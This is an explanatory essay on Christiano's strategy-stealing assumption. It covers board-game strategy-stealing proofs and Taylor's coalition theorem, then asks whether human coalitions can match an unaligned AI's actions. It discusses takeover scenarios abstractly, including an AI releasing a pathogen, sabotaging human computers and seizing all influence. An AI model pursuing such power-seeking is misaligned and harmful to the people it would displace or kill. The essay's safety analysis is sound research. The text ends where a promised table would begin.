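# Does the strategy-stealing assumption hold when AI and human coalitions can take different actions?

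## The argument in board games and in AI safety

A strategy-stealing argument is a proof in game theory that the second player of certain two-player games cannot force a win, because the first player could use any winning strategy the second player had. John Nash devised the argument in the 1940s for the board game Hex, and mathematicians have since applied it to many other games. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano borrowed the name for the strategy-stealing assumption, a claim about the long-run future. It concerns unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their human principals do not share. Christiano's claim is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. If the assumption holds, people who start with most of the world's resources can expect to keep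 most of the influence over the future, even if hostile AI systems exist.

The proof for board games and the claim about AI both depend on symmetry between the two sides. In Hex, the rules give both players the same moves with the same effects. Nothing guarantees such symmetry between an AI and a coalition of people, who may differ in what they can do and in what can hurt them.

### Stealing a strategy in Hex and Chomp

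Two players, Red and Blue, play Hex on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. They take turns placing a stone on an empty cell, and stones never move once placed. Red tries to build an unbroken chain from top to bottom, and Blue tries to build one from left to right. The game cannot end in a draw, because on a full board either the red stones connected to the top edge reach the bottom, or the blue stones along their border form a chain from left to right. Since Hex is finite and has no draws, chance or hidden information, one of the players must be able to force a win, but this does not show which one.

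Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, sketch Nash's answer, which in full runs as follows.

1. Suppose the second player has a winning strategy, a rule that gives a reply to every position and always ends in a win.
2. The first player puts a stone on any cell and from then on pretends it is not there.
3. The first player now sits where a second player would sit, waiting for the opponent's "opening" move, and answers it by the winning rule. (The board is symmetric, so a reflection turns a rule for Blue into a rule for Red.)
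4. If the rule calls for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player already holds that cell. A stone goes on some other cell, and that one becomes the stone to ignore.
5. The rule wins by supposition, and a surplus stone of one's own cannot break one's own chain. So the first player wins.
6. Both players would then win the same game, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, and since one of the two must have one, the first player does.

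The strategy-stealing argument is shorter for the game of Chomp. The board is a bar of chocolate whose top-left square is poisoned. Players take turns choosing a remaining square and eating it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned square loses. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom-right square. Either this move wins, or the second player has a winning reply. Any opening move removes the bottom-right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply, left the same squares, and won.

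The strategy-stealing argument is easy to follow in Chomp on a three-by-three bar. If the first player takes only the corner square opposite the poison, the second player should bite at the centre. That leaves an L of five squares, the top row and the left column, with the poison where they meet. Whoever has to move from the L loses, because the opponent can copy each bite on the other arm until only the poison is left. The first player should therefore have opened at the centre, which leaves the second player to move from the same L.

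### The two conditions

The strategy-stealing argument applies to a game only if both players have the same moves available with the same results, and an extra move is never a disadvantage.

Go shows that strategy stealing can fail even when both players have the same moves, if those moves lead to different results for each. Go players may pass, so on an empty board with no other adjustment, the first player, Black, could take over any winning strategy of White's by passing on the first turn. Since the 1930s, however, White has usually received compensation points, called komi, for moving second (6.5 points under Japanese rules). Suppose White has a strategy that never lets Black lead by more than 6 points on the board. With komi, White is sure to win by at least half a point. If Black passes and then plays the same strategy, Black will trail by no more than 6 points on the board, but White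 still gets the 6.5 points. Black may therefore lose by as much as 12.5 points, so the copied strategy no longer guarantees a win.

Chess fails the second condition. It has positions, called zugzwang, in which every legal move makes things worse and the player to move would rather pass. White therefore can't safely waste a move to take over Black's role, because the wasted move may do damage. Nobody has proved whether perfect play gives White a win, Black a win or a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, observed that if players could pass, White would be sure of at least a draw. White would play a winning first move if there were one and otherwise pass, leaving Black with no winning move either.

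Rex, a variant of Hex, isolates the same condition more cleanly. It uses the same board and moves, but the player who completes a chain loses. An extra stone is now a disadvantage, so the first player is no longer guaranteed a win. On boards with an odd number of cells per side, the second player can force a win.

### A strategy exists, but which?

The Hex proof shows that the first player can win, but not how. Finding a winning opening has taken heavy computation. By 2013 researchers had solved every opening on the 9-by-9 board and one opening on the 10-by-10, both smaller than the standard board. The Chomp proof also doesn't show how to win on a large bar.

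Bodwin and Grossman asked whether the failure to identify a winning move is a defect of the known proofs or something deeper. They begin with an extreme case, in which a rule is added to any two-player game, however hard, that lets the first player choose which side to play. Strategy-stealing shows that the first player of the new game can do at least as well as the second, but finding the right choice requires working out who wins the original game. They then prove that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard in two natural families of games, one modelled on Hex and one on Chomp. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists for such problems. The result applies to each family as a whole, and particular games within them can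 be easy, as square Chomp is.

This matters for Christiano's claim because an analogous strategy may exist for humans without their being able to find it, and they would have to find it to gain influence over the future.

### Christiano's version

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving ends that humans like. The argument for this divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. It relies on the strategy-stealing assumption for the premise that every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does. Given that premise, the hundred parties are interchangeable, so each should expect one hundredth of the resources, and the human groups together should expect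 99%. Christiano credits this reasoning to Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it for an abstract class of games in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*.

The groups are supposed to gain flexible influence, which is power over the future whose use its holders can decide later. The flexibility matters because an unaligned AI may have a fixed goal from the start (the standard example is filling the universe with paperclips), whereas humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that serves them therefore cannot simply aim at the final goal. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote in a summary he posted under Christiano's essay that aligned AI might have to be better than its rivals to make up for this. Flexible influence is the proposed solution. If a good plan for making paperclips starts with acquiring money, computers and a strong position, then most of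 that plan also suits someone who wants to acquire the same things and decide later how to use them.

Christiano focuses on influence because he thinks the long-term outcome depends on which outcomes are physically achievable and how much weight each set of preferences carries in choosing among them. He thinks present decisions barely affect the range of achievable outcomes, which depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space faster would bring more of them within reach, but decisions made now shift that timetable by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. He also expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes in time, since any inefficient outcome could be changed in a way that everyone would prefer. Extinction aside, that leaves the weights as what people can still affect, and preferences today get much of their weight from the resources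 of those who hold them.

The efficiency step is the least secure, and Christiano says it is not obvious because bargaining can fail. Wei Dai replied in the comments on the essay that the step amounts to claiming that coordination is easy in the long run, when it might well be hard.

Strategy-stealing looks easiest when the goal is to gather resources. An aligned AI can copy exactly what an unaligned AI does to make money, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". Christiano thinks the same is true of most ways of gathering resources. Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone might gain influence by preferring to work with people who share their values. Others can copy this only if their values are at least as common, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the reverse. Christiano also imagines a parliament with obscure rules that happen to favour one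 set of values. The disadvantaged members cannot copy the manoeuvres that exploit those rules. At best they can, as a group, keep open the option of setting up a different parliament, and he is unsure whether even this would make the strategy-stealing assumption hold.

Dai asked how an aligned AI could copy a plan it could not observe or understand. Christiano answered that it would run whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find the plan, so it would not need to watch its opponent and imitate it. The name "strategy stealing" comes from the board-game proof, where the stolen strategy is also hypothetical. Dai thought "strategy matching" would be a better term.

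### Who is in the human coalition

Christiano's version of the assumption compares an unaligned AI with "a similarly-sized group of humans". Size here has to mean resources, since the example divides up the world's resources and not its population. The human coalition has to include whatever AI systems reliably act for the humans. If "humans" meant people with no AI systems of their own, the claim would fail as soon as machines planned better than people do, and the bank account example would make no sense, because there an aligned AI does the copying.

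So the assumption takes for granted that someone has solved the alignment problem of building AI systems that do what their principals want. Christiano lists the lack of a solution first among eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers it the most important. If every sufficiently capable AI ended up trying to make paperclips, building a very capable AI would be a good strategy only for people who want paperclips.

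It also affects how one counts the 99%. Resources that people hand to an AI system they wrongly trust should count toward the unaligned share, whoever legally owns them. Christiano conceded in the discussion that he was particularly worried about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep at least that share. He was less sure how the world would reach that starting point, because he usually worried about scenarios in which nobody solves alignment and people deploy the systems anyway. It made most sense to him in a world where many AI systems improve gradually, alignment mostly works, and a few unaligned systems appear through accident or malice.

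### An approximation, an assumption or a goal

Christiano says there is no clean argument for the assumption. He thinks it "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth for people to act as if it were, and then study how it could fail. It appeals to him because it lowers the bar for alignment research. An AI system would have to compete for flexible influence on its users' behalf without falling behind, but it would not need to embody a correct theory of human values, because the question of values could wait until later.

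In a poll on the essay's page, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Few shared his confidence. The median was 28%, and only four gave a probability above 50%. The respondents were volunteers on one forum, some of them alignment researchers, so the poll shows only that some informed readers doubted the assumption.

Dai objected to the word "assumption". He read Christiano's essay as recommending a project, which was to work on whatever would make the proposition true, rather than as taking the proposition as given and drawing conclusions from it. Such a project is worth pursuing only if success would give people most of what they really want and is not too hard to achieve. If either condition failed, Dai thought effort would be better spent elsewhere, for instance on getting far enough ahead to prevent unaligned AI from arising,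 or on persuading governments to do so together.

Christiano replied that he had meant "assumption" in the ordinary sense of a premise for other arguments, such as an argument that a particular AI design leads to an acceptable outcome if strategy-stealing holds. He agreed that the research goal deserved its own name. Dai then pointed out that this premise is stronger than the essay's claim, which is that humans can match the AI's influence. To conclude that the outcome is acceptable, one must also assume that matching its influence is enough. Dai described a case in which it is not enough. Some decisions of enormous consequence may have to be made early, as measured by the amount of computation that has taken place rather than by the date. A coalition that put off those decisions to race for resources could keep its full share and still lose much of that share's value. A difference between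 the actions of humans and AI systems directly threatens the narrower claim that humans can match the AI's influence, whether or not matching it would be enough.

### What changes between the board and the world

Unlike Hex, which has two players, Christiano's example has a hundred parties, and the 99 human groups compete with one another as well as with the AI. The argument therefore requires that any two of the hundred could swap roles without changing what each role receives. It is not enough for one human group to match the AI one-on-one.

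Another difference is that Hex players take turns and see the whole board, while players in Taylor's model all act at the same time. With simultaneous moves, no player has a spare first move to throw away, so the argument no longer needs the condition that an extra move never hurts. It depends entirely on the other condition, that every player has the same moves with the same results.

The third change is in what the players receive. The proof for Hex relies on the fact that exactly one player wins. Influence can be divided, so one party can hold 1% and the other 99% without contradiction. Christiano's version therefore needs a different argument: if the shares always add up to one and the parties are interchangeable, each can expect an equal share.

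## The coalition theorem and its conditions

Jessica Taylor's theorem makes the argument from equal shares precise. A large majority can secure a share of the total close to its share of the players by splitting into groups that each copy the minority. The proof is short but relies on several conditions.

### Unit-sum games

In a unit-sum game, each of n players picks an action from a set A and then receives a share of the total. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to one. They can depend on everyone's actions and on x, a fact about the world that the players may not know when they choose.

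In an earlier essay, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Taylor gives an example of such a fact. The sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel absorbs only one of the two colours. An AI system buys panels for an undecided user. If 60% of all panels bought absorb green light, the system can spend 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. The user then generates the same percentage of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns. The system only has to estimate which panels its competitors are buying, not which colour the sun will turn. Taylor suggests that an aligned AI could copy a rival's discount rate in the same way, or its preferences about which parts of the universe to settle. The coalition theorem turns this idea into a general guarantee.

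A coalition is a set of players, and its policy is a probability distribution over the joint actions of its members. For example, two players might toss one coin and both choose red on heads and blue on tails. Separate coalitions draw their joint actions independently. A coalition's expected share is the sum of its members' shares, averaged over these draws.

The game is symmetric if swapping the actions of any two players swaps their shares and leaves everyone else's share unchanged. Two players who choose the same action therefore always get the same share.

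Taylor's formula for symmetry contains a slip. It requires that sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) = sₚ₍ᵢ₎(x, aₚ₍₁₎, …, aₚ₍ₙ₎), where sᵢ is player i's share and p is any rearrangement of the players. *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (Ham, 2013) shows that with three or more players this condition, which the economists Dasgupta and Maskin used in 1986, forces all players to receive equal payoffs. In a unit-sum game, everyone would then get 1/n whatever they did. For example, let players 1, 2 and 3 choose red, blue and blue, in a game where the only player on red takes everything. If p sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, the formula equates player 1's share, which is everything, with player 2's share when the choices are blue, blue and red, which is nothing because player 3 is then the one on red. The correct condition is sₚ₍ᵢ₎(x, a₁, …, aₙ) = sᵢ(x, aₚ₍₁₎, …, aₚ₍ₙ₎), so that whoever takes over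 a player's action also takes over that player's share. Taylor's proofs need only this version, so the slip doesn't affect them.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

Taylor's main result is Theorem 2. Let k be a whole number greater than 1, and suppose that a coalition in a symmetric unit-sum game contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players. Then, given the policies of all the other players, the coalition has a policy that secures at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares, whatever x is.

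1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single minority of m players. The minority makes up at most 1/k of all players, so the majority has at least (k − 1) × m members.
2. Divide the majority into k − 1 blocks of m players each. Any players left over may do as they like.
3. Let each block draw a joint action from the minority's policy, independently of the minority and of the other blocks.
4. Pair the members of one block with the members of the minority and swap their actions. Both groups draw from the same policy, so the swapped outcome is exactly as likely as the original. By symmetry, the two groups' shares swap too. Averaged over all draws, they therefore have equal expected shares, and this is true for each value of x.
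5. The minority and the k − 1 blocks now make k groups with equal expected shares. Together these can't exceed one, so the minority gets at most 1/k. The rest goes to the majority.

In Christiano's example, k is 100 and each of the 99 human groups forms its own block, with none left over. The guarantee for other coalitions depends on the largest k that fits.

| Coalition's share of the players | Largest k | Blocks | Guaranteed expected share |
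|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 99/100 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 40% | none | none | none |

Because k must be a whole number, the guarantee rises in steps, and narrow majorities lose the most. A coalition with slightly less than two-thirds of the players is guaranteed only half the total, while one with slightly less than 99% is guaranteed 98/99 of it, about a hundredth of a percentage point below its share of the players.

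The guarantee is for expected shares, so a coalition can still end up with nothing. If the rules gave everything to one player chosen at random, a coalition of 99% of the players would have an expected share of 99% and a 1% chance of getting nothing.

### How a majority can lose

Subtracting 1/n from every share turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum game. A reader of Taylor's essay took Theorem 2 to mean that a majority can always at least break even in a symmetric zero-sum game. The reader then found a counterexample to that claim, which another forum member simplified to a game with five players and two colours.

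Each of five players picks red or blue. Everyone on the more popular colour pays 1, and the players on the less popular colour divide the money equally. If all five pick the same colour, nobody pays. Suppose two players form a coalition, and one picks red and the other blue. The other three then have only two kinds of reply, if we ignore which colour is which.

| The three choose | Totals | Payoff to the three | Payoff to the two |
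|---|---|---|---|
| all blue | 4 blue, 1 red | −3 | −1 + 4 = +3 |
| two blue, one red | 3 blue, 2 red | −2 + 1½ = −½ | −1 + 1½ = +½ |

So the three always lose, even if they see the other two players' choices first. Payoffs can be converted into shares by adding 1 to each player's payoff and dividing by five. A player on the popular colour then gets nothing, and the players on the other colour split everything. If the three divide two to one, each side has one player on the winning colour and gets half the total. If the three all choose the same colour, they get nothing. They can therefore get at most 50% of the shares, although they make up 60% of the players.

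The coalition of three loses because of its leftover player. Two of its members can copy the pair by taking one colour each, and in the payment version each pair then gains ½. The fifth player has nobody to pair up with, so whichever colour this player picks becomes the popular one. This player pays 1, which covers both pairs' gains. Copying works for the two-player block, but the coalition also bears the loss of its third member.

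The three are not hurt by being a majority, since the same rules can favour a majority coalition. With seven players, a coalition of four can put two members on each colour. The smaller colour group then has at most three players, two of them from the coalition, so the coalition is sure of at least two-thirds of the shares with only 57% of the players.

A version with more colours shows that Theorem 2 is sharp, meaning that no better guarantee holds for all symmetric unit-sum games. Each player picks one of m colours, where m is the size of the minority, and the players on the least popular colours split everything equally. The minority puts one member on each colour. The average colour has n/m players, so each least popular colour has at most k players, where k is n/m rounded down. This is the largest k that Theorem 2 can use. The minority has one member on each of these colours, so it gets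 at least 1/k and the majority gets at most (k − 1)/k.

With 299 players and a minority of 100, for example, the majority of 199 is guaranteed only half, because it can form only one block of 100, with 99 members left over. One extra member would complete a second block and raise the guarantee to two-thirds.

Leftover players therefore matter a great deal when the two sides are close in size. They hardly matter in Christiano's example.

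### Minorities have no guarantee

The table for Theorem 2 has no figure for 40% because of Taylor's other result, Theorem 1. For any number of players and any ε > 0, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every majority coalition can secure at least 1 − ε of the expected shares.

Taylor proves this with a game in which each player names a number from 1 to k, where k is large enough that 1/k is no more than ε. The players who name the most popular number split the prize, and the lower number wins a tie. A majority coalition picks a number at random and has all its members name it, so that number always wins. Each outsider has a one-in-k chance of naming it too. More than half of the n players share the prize, so an outsider who names the winning number gets less than 2/n of it. There are fewer than n/2 outsiders, so together they can expect at most 1/k of the prize. With 100 players and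 a thousand numbers, a coalition of 51 can expect more than 99.9% of the prize.

Therefore, no strategy can guarantee a minority a fixed positive share in every symmetric game, even if it has 49% of the players. An unaligned AI with 1% of resources cannot count on keeping its 1% if everyone else unites against it. Humans, too, could no longer rely on the theorem if they held less than half.

Theorem 1 requires the majority to keep its number secret. Taylor doubted that a large coalition could do this, because a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Theorem 2 doesn't require a large coalition to keep a secret, because its blocks draw their numbers separately and none is larger than the minority.

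### What the proof uses

The copying argument in Theorem 2 relies on four conditions, besides the fixed total:

- Everyone chooses from the same set of actions.
- Shares depend on what the players do and not on who they are.
- The majority knows the minority's policy.
- Each block can coordinate its members as well as the minority coordinates its own.

The last step of the proof relies on the total being fixed. If the minority could destroy part of it, limiting the minority's share would not secure the rest for the majority.

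The majority has to know the probabilities in the minority's policy, but not the action that the minority actually draws. It doesn't need even the probabilities if the minority and the blocks, treated as k players, form a finite symmetric game. As Ham notes, Nash proved in 1951 that every such game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same randomised strategy. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. So if every block uses the equilibrium policy, the minority can do no better than use it too, which gives it at most 1/k. The majority does have to calculate the equilibrium, though, instead of copying the minority's policy.

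This alternative works only if the number of actions is finite, the majority knows the odds for x, and the minority has no extra information about x. When the odds are unknown, knowing the rival's policy is valuable. Suppose two players each guess whether the sun will turn green or blue. A player who is right when the other is wrong takes everything, and otherwise they split equally. If one player is known to guess green, the other can guarantee half only by copying that guess. Tossing a coin instead would give an expected share of a quarter if the sun turns green and three-quarters if it turns blue.

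The coordination condition has no effect when the minority is a single player, because every block is then a single player too. For a larger minority, it can have a large effect. In *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) compared coalitions that can share random draws with coalitions whose members must randomise separately.

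In one of their games, three players each show "one" or "two". If exactly two match, the odd one out pays 1 to each of them. If two players toss a shared coin and always match, the third loses an average of 1 per round. If they have to randomise separately, they cannot force any loss on the third player. In terms of shares, the pair can secure five-sixths of the total with a shared coin and two-thirds without one. A block without a shared coin couldn't copy the pair's policy, because two separate coins match only half the time.

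The advantage varies from game to game. Buck and colleagues found that in a three-player version of rock-paper-scissors, a pair can take an average of 2/3 per round from the third player with shared draws and 1/2 without them. If the odd one out in the first game receives the payments instead of making them, the pair needs no shared coin, because its members can agree beforehand that one will show "one" and the other "two".

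Because Theorem 2 requires that shares not depend on who the players are, its "99%" is a share of players, whereas Christiano's is a share of resources. Applying the theorem to resources means representing a party with ten times another's resources as ten players, and assuming that each unit of resources can do the same things whoever holds it.

A weaker kind of symmetry is sometimes enough. Ham describes a game with three players in a circle that stays the same if everyone moves round one place, but not if two players trade seats. If all three draw independently from the same policy, each seat still has the same expected share, so the copying argument works. With larger blocks or leftover players, the proof generally needs the full condition that any two players can swap without changing the game.

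### Different action sets

When defining a unit-sum game, Taylor says in passing that each player could have a different action set "but it doesn't matter". This is true of the definition itself, because the players' shares can still be non-negative and add up to one whatever actions each player has.

The symmetry condition gives one player's action to another player. If the second player does not have that action, the condition refers to an outcome that the rules do not define. Theorem 2 assumes symmetry, so it does not apply to games where one player has an action that another lacks.

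Suppose a hundred players normally get equal shares, but one of them has an extra action that takes everything. The game is still unit-sum. If that player uses the extra action, the other 99 get nothing, even though they form a coalition of 99%. Knowing exactly what the player will do and coordinating perfectly doesn't help them, because they can't take the same action.

Giving all hundred players the same action set would not help if the shares still depended on who took each action. For example, every player could have a button marked "take everything" that worked for only one of them.

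Taylor's remark does hold if the action sets differ only in name. Ham shows that players in a symmetric game can have differently labelled actions, as long as the actions can be matched one-to-one so that the payoffs correspond.

Actions that refer to particular players can break symmetry in a subtler way. In the discussion of the colour game, one participant had first proposed a game in which five people each pick a partner, and everyone who is not in a mutual pair pays a dollar to everyone else. This game is not symmetric in Taylor's sense, although it sounds fair. Suppose players 1 and 2 pick each other, and player 3 also picks player 1. Players 2 and 3 have chosen the same action, "pick player 1", so symmetry requires them to get the same payoff, but their payoffs differ because only player 2 is in a mutual pair. The participant accepted this objection and proposed the colour game instead,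 because a colour means the same thing whoever picks it.

Many real strategies have a particular target. If an AI's strategy is to sabotage the humans' computers, humans who copied it exactly would sabotage their own. They would have to attack the AI's computers instead, and that would be as effective only if the AI's computers were as easy to sabotage as the humans'. Taylor proposed treating each action as a rule that maps an agent's own situation to a strategy, but did not find it obvious how to interpret another agent's policy this way.

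## What it means for two sides to have the same actions

Anyone who applies Taylor's theorem to AI systems and coalitions of people has to list the actions open to each side, because no rules define them as the rules of a board game define each player's moves. Whether the lists match depends on what a side needs before an action counts as available to it, and on how much detail the lists use to describe what each side does.

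### Possible, findable, acceptable

An action can be available to a side in three senses. It is possible if the side has the physical means to carry it out, findable if the side can pick it out from the alternatives and understand it well enough to use it, and acceptable if the side would take it knowing the consequences.

An action can count as "possible" for a side only if that side has the means to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which she would have if she were standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. Similarly, an AI system that could design a weapon but has no laboratory has only the general ability to make one.

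*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's argument, gives an example of an action that is impossible for an unaided person. The Go program AlphaGo may choose its moves by searching through more continuations than a person could compute. But a person with a computer could run the same program, and the human coalition includes the AI systems that reliably act for it, so it can take many actions of this kind. Differences that come from people having bodies would remain. For example, an AI with its own power supply could survive ten years without a harvest, while people would need ten years of stored food.

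A player may be able to take a winning action without knowing which action it is. Anyone can turn the dial of a safe to the right combination, but few people know the combination. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) gives a small game as an example. Player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, and then player B chooses 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match, and otherwise B wins. B knows that one of the two moves wins but can't tell which. B can win half the time by tossing a coin, but would always win if B knew A's choice. If B had to match a secret number between one and a million, a random guess would win once in a million games on average, even though B could physically make any of the moves.

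*Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) uses the word "power" only for a coalition that has a strategy, knows that it has one, and knows what it is. In the paper's wartime example, the British know from an intelligence report that they have a strategy for saving a convoy, but they don't know what it is.

A human broker could place every order in a trading strategy that no human understands, so the strategy is possible for humans, but no human could work out which orders to place. How much a side needs to understand depends on what it has been given. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a hedge fund learns that a competitor trains a large machine-learning model on market data. A fund without competent engineers couldn't use this information, but it could run the same strategy if it had the competitor's training code and data. A very competent fund might need only the instruction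 to make as much money as possible.

A side may be able to discover and carry out an action but find it unacceptable. For example, an AI that wants only to spread might use up most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. People could learn to do the same, but they would be destroying what they wanted the galaxy for.

When a side could take an action but refuses to, game theorists would normally keep the action in its action set and give it a low payoff. This doesn't work in Taylor's model, because the payoffs are shares of influence and don't reflect a player's other wishes. A side that refuses an action that would raise its share therefore does no better than a side that lacks the action. But the refusing side can still change its mind, so its rival can't count on the refusal.

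The senses also affect one another. People cannot judge whether they would accept the consequences of a plan they do not understand, so an action that isn't findable may not be acceptable either.

### One attack, four descriptions

Suppose an unaligned AI releases a pathogen that kills most people. Whether the human coalition has the same action depends on how we describe the AI's action.

| Level of description | What the AI does | Do humans have this action? | Would it gain them as much? |
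|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily movement | Opens a certain vial | Yes | No, it would kill them |
| Plan | Infects its rival with a pathogen | No, computers have no cells to infect | Does not arise |
| Rule for turning a situation into a strategy | Attacks whatever its rival needs to survive | Yes, for instance by cutting the AI's power | Only if power supplies are as easy to destroy as people |
| Procedure for finding plans | Searches for the plan that gains the most influence | Yes, if an aligned AI searches as well | Only if equally good plans exist from where humans stand |

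The rule in the third row corresponds to Taylor's proposal to interpret actions as "ways of turning one's context into a resource-gathering strategy". An AI and a human coalition can follow the same rule of this kind and do quite different things, because they start from different places and face different rivals.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives a similar example, in which killing all humans might increase an AI's power but could not increase humanity's. It therefore suggests the procedure in the last row, where people copy the AI's way of coming up with such a plan instead of the plan itself.

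Christiano had given Wei Dai much the same answer, but Dai doubted that the two AIs could use the same procedure, since only the unaligned one plans towards a fixed final goal. Christiano confirmed that the aligned AI would look for a plan useful for many possible goals, so even at this level the two sides are not doing exactly the same thing.

Coarser descriptions make the two sides' action sets look more alike, but we can infer less from them about the results. In a chess endgame where one player has a king and queen and the other has only a king, both can "play as well as possible", but the player with only a king cannot win. Under a coarse enough description, both sides have the same actions in every game, including games that one side is bound to lose.

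A standard construction in game theory shows what goes wrong. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) explains that any two-player game can be made symmetric by assigning the players' roles at random before play. A strategy in the new game specifies what to do in either role. In chess, for example, it would cover playing both White and Black. Both players now choose from the same strategies, and each strategy's payoff is its average over the two roles.

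Assigning roles at random makes the players symmetric only until the draw. Suppose the original game always gives 90% of the total to one role and 10% to the other. Each player expects 50% before the draw, but afterwards one is sure of 90%, and the other gets 10% even if they know how to play the better role. The AI and human coalitions will not have their roles assigned at random, so a common strategy that covers both roles does not give them equal shares.

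One can also sort players into roles and require symmetry only among players in the same role. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of how researchers model games from simulation data, notes that every game is symmetric in this sense if each player has its own role. In Christiano's example, one could put the 99 human groups in one role and the AI in another. If the groups all followed the same policy, they could expect equal shares of whatever the AI left them, but the AI might leave them 99% of the total or nothing.

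### Analogous actions

People cannot always copy an AI's action, so the strategy-stealing assumption has to be about analogous actions. Two sides' actions are analogous if each gives the side taking it the same share, even if the actions look different.

The share also depends on what the other side does, so an exact definition has to match the actions of both. Call two equally large sides A and B. Let s_A(a, b) be A's share when A does a and B does b, and let s_B(a, b) be B's share. Suppose f gives B's counterpart for each of A's actions, and g gives A's counterpart for each of B's. The counterparts are analogous if

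s_B(g(b), f(a)) = s_A(a, b)

for every a and b. In words, if both sides switch to the counterpart of what the other was doing, B gets what A was getting. When the shares add up to one, A also gets what B was getting.

Having the same actions does not make a game symmetric. Tuyls and colleagues use the example of the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people each choose between the opera and the cinema. If both go to the opera, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both go to the cinema, the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get nothing. The two people have the same actions, but going to the opera together is worth more to the first than to the second.

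Renaming the actions "go to my favourite" and "go to the other's favourite" makes this game symmetric. This works only because, when they go together, each person gets 3 at their own favourite and 2 at the other's. If the first person got 5 from the opera instead of 3, the names would still fit both players, but their payoffs would no longer match.

Identical actions are not necessary either. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Ham uses the game to show that a game can be fair even if it changes when the players are swapped and their actions keep the same names. In the notation above, f can leave the matching player's choice unchanged, while g swaps heads and tails for the other player. Either player can also secure an even chance of winning by tossing the coin.

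Christiano's assumption requires that, for each action the AI has, humans have one that gains at least as much. The AI does not need a counterpart for every human action. If humans have extra actions, and the shares are symmetric for the actions both sides have, the human groups can use only the shared actions and copy the AI as before. This guarantee can fail if the AI has actions that humans lack.

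Defining counterparts by their payoffs can make the argument circular. If "humans have an analogous strategy" means only that humans have a strategy that gains as much influence, it restates the claim it was meant to support. The argument needs an independent reason to expect equal payoffs. When both sides are making money, there is such a reason to the extent that a dollar buys the same amount of computing whoever spends it. There is no obvious reason when humans can cut an AI's power and the AI's counterpart is releasing a pathogen.

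### How much symmetry is enough?

Alignment researcher Chris van Merwijk argued in a post that AI systems defending people need broadly the same capabilities as the systems they defend against. In a discussion with him under the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said he would not describe the strategy-stealing assumption as being about a symmetric game, because the two sides have quite different goals and one side's gain is not always the other's loss. In Shah's view, the assumption requires only that the two sides have approximately the same actions available.

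Shah gave the example of terrorists who secretly shoot people to weaken a state. The state could secretly shoot terrorists too. It usually has better options, so the two sides behave differently, but the stronger side can still fall back on copying the weaker side, which helps it keep its majority of resources.

Van Merwijk replied that causing a pandemic that kills everyone and preventing one are clearly different problems. One would have to argue, as he tried to do in his own post, that prevention takes largely the same skills and technology. He also gave an example from computer security. The team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, used mathematical proofs to rule out large classes of attack, which is an entirely different kind of work from finding and exploiting a flaw in an operating system.

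He added that the original strategy-stealing argument assumes literal symmetry, and that it extends to other cases only if they are nearly symmetric. Both sides would need similar intermediate goals, and the same initial resources would have to produce similar results for each side. He suggested that the benefit of initial resources would have to be roughly linear, so that doubling the resources roughly doubles the benefit.

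Shah agreed that the formal argument relies on literal symmetry. He said that Christiano applies it to asymmetric situations that one can treat as roughly symmetric by assuming that both players first need to accumulate resources and power.

Shah's reply is strongest for a long contest over money and computers, in which both sides want much the same things and can get them in much the same ways. It is weaker for an attack that requires few resources. If a small group with one laboratory could start a lethal pandemic, it would not have to win a contest for resources first. The defenders might have 99 times as much money, but that would help them only to the extent that spending more prevented pandemics.

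Even Shah's example of the state and the terrorists depends on more than having the same actions. Both sides can shoot, but the same effort may bring them very different results, because terrorists can find members of the public on any street while the state has to discover who the terrorists are.

The two men largely agreed on how their claims fit together. Van Merwijk's thesis is that the defenders' AI must be at least as capable as the attackers', and strategy stealing implies that it would not need to be more capable. Van Merwijk suspected that neither claim is entirely right.

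### Sorting Christiano's eleven failures

Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Eight are mainly about actions, and the table sorts these by the sense of availability each one mainly violates, using his numbering.

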